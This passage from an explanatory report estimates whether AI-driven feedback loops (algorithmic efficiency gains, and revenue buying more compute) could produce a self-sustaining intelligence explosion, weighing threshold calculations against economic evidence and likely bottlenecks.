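Better data on efficiency would help most in predicting that size. Tadepalli finds that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

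### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) express the same condition in terms of Epoch AI's index of general ability. They trace one extra point through three steps:

1. The better model raises research effort by some fraction $\varepsilon$.
2. More effort eventually raises the efficiency of algorithms by about the same proportion, because both have roughly tripled each year.
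3. Each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index.

One point therefore leads to another $6.5\varepsilon$ points. Progress sustains its own acceleration if this is more than 1, so $\varepsilon$ has to be above about 0.15. That means each point has to increase research effort by more than about 15%.

To estimate the actual productivity gain per point, they use a fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's engineers. Claude's score had risen 16 points since February 2025, and $4^{1/16}$ is about 1.09, or 9% per point. At 15% per point, the gain would have been about ninefold. At 9%, one extra point eventually leads to another 0.56 points, then 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points including the first, so AI amplifies each improvement without starting a runaway process.

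Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. With $\lambda$ at 0.75, METR's October assessment of Anthropic implies that effort rose about 2.1-fold in total, or less than 5% per point over 16 points. But Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect to be growing, since recent models have helped researchers much more than early ones did.

The threshold is uncertain too. It is based on the assumption that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but one cited estimate, which covers all stages of AI development, is tenfold. If efficiency grew tenfold while research inputs still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. If efficiency grew 2.5-fold, the threshold would rise to about 18%. The calibration therefore gives only weak evidence that AI progress is below the threshold.

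An acceleration might also be short. If running a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them free, the total cost only halves. Or the acceleration might be limited to fields such as mathematics, where computers can check the results.

### Paying for more chips

AI can also increase research effort by earning money. Better models bring in more revenue, which buys more chips for training, experiments and running AI researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this economic loop could sustain an acceleration even if AI did not improve its own algorithms. For that to happen, each increase in output would have to pay for enough compute and data to raise output again by at least as much.

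80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* argues that the evidence for this loop is stronger than for software feedback. Leading AI companies have increased their compute three- to fourfold a year while their revenue has grown four- to fivefold. Between 1971 and 2011, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold and the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold, so computing power doubled almost five times for each doubling of investment. However, investors have paid for much of the recent growth in compute, so that growth does not show that revenue alone could pay for it.

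The loops could also reinforce each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of research in other sectors. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks do not change this result if automation advances fast enough, but that may be hard to achieve in research that requires physical experiments.

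Economists often expect the effects to be slower. In a review of economic models, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research would speed up a transformation of growth but might not cause one by itself. Machines that can build more machines would have a more reliable effect. 80,000 Hours describes a similar split between people who expect a software-driven intelligence explosion within 3 to 12 months and those who expect gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years, driven by chips and robots.

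Businesses have not yet seen much of the extra output that the economic loop needs. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

Local opposition could also slow the loop. It led developers to cancel at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and about $85 billion worth of projects over three years. That sum is still small compared with what the largest cloud companies plan to spend in 2026 alone.
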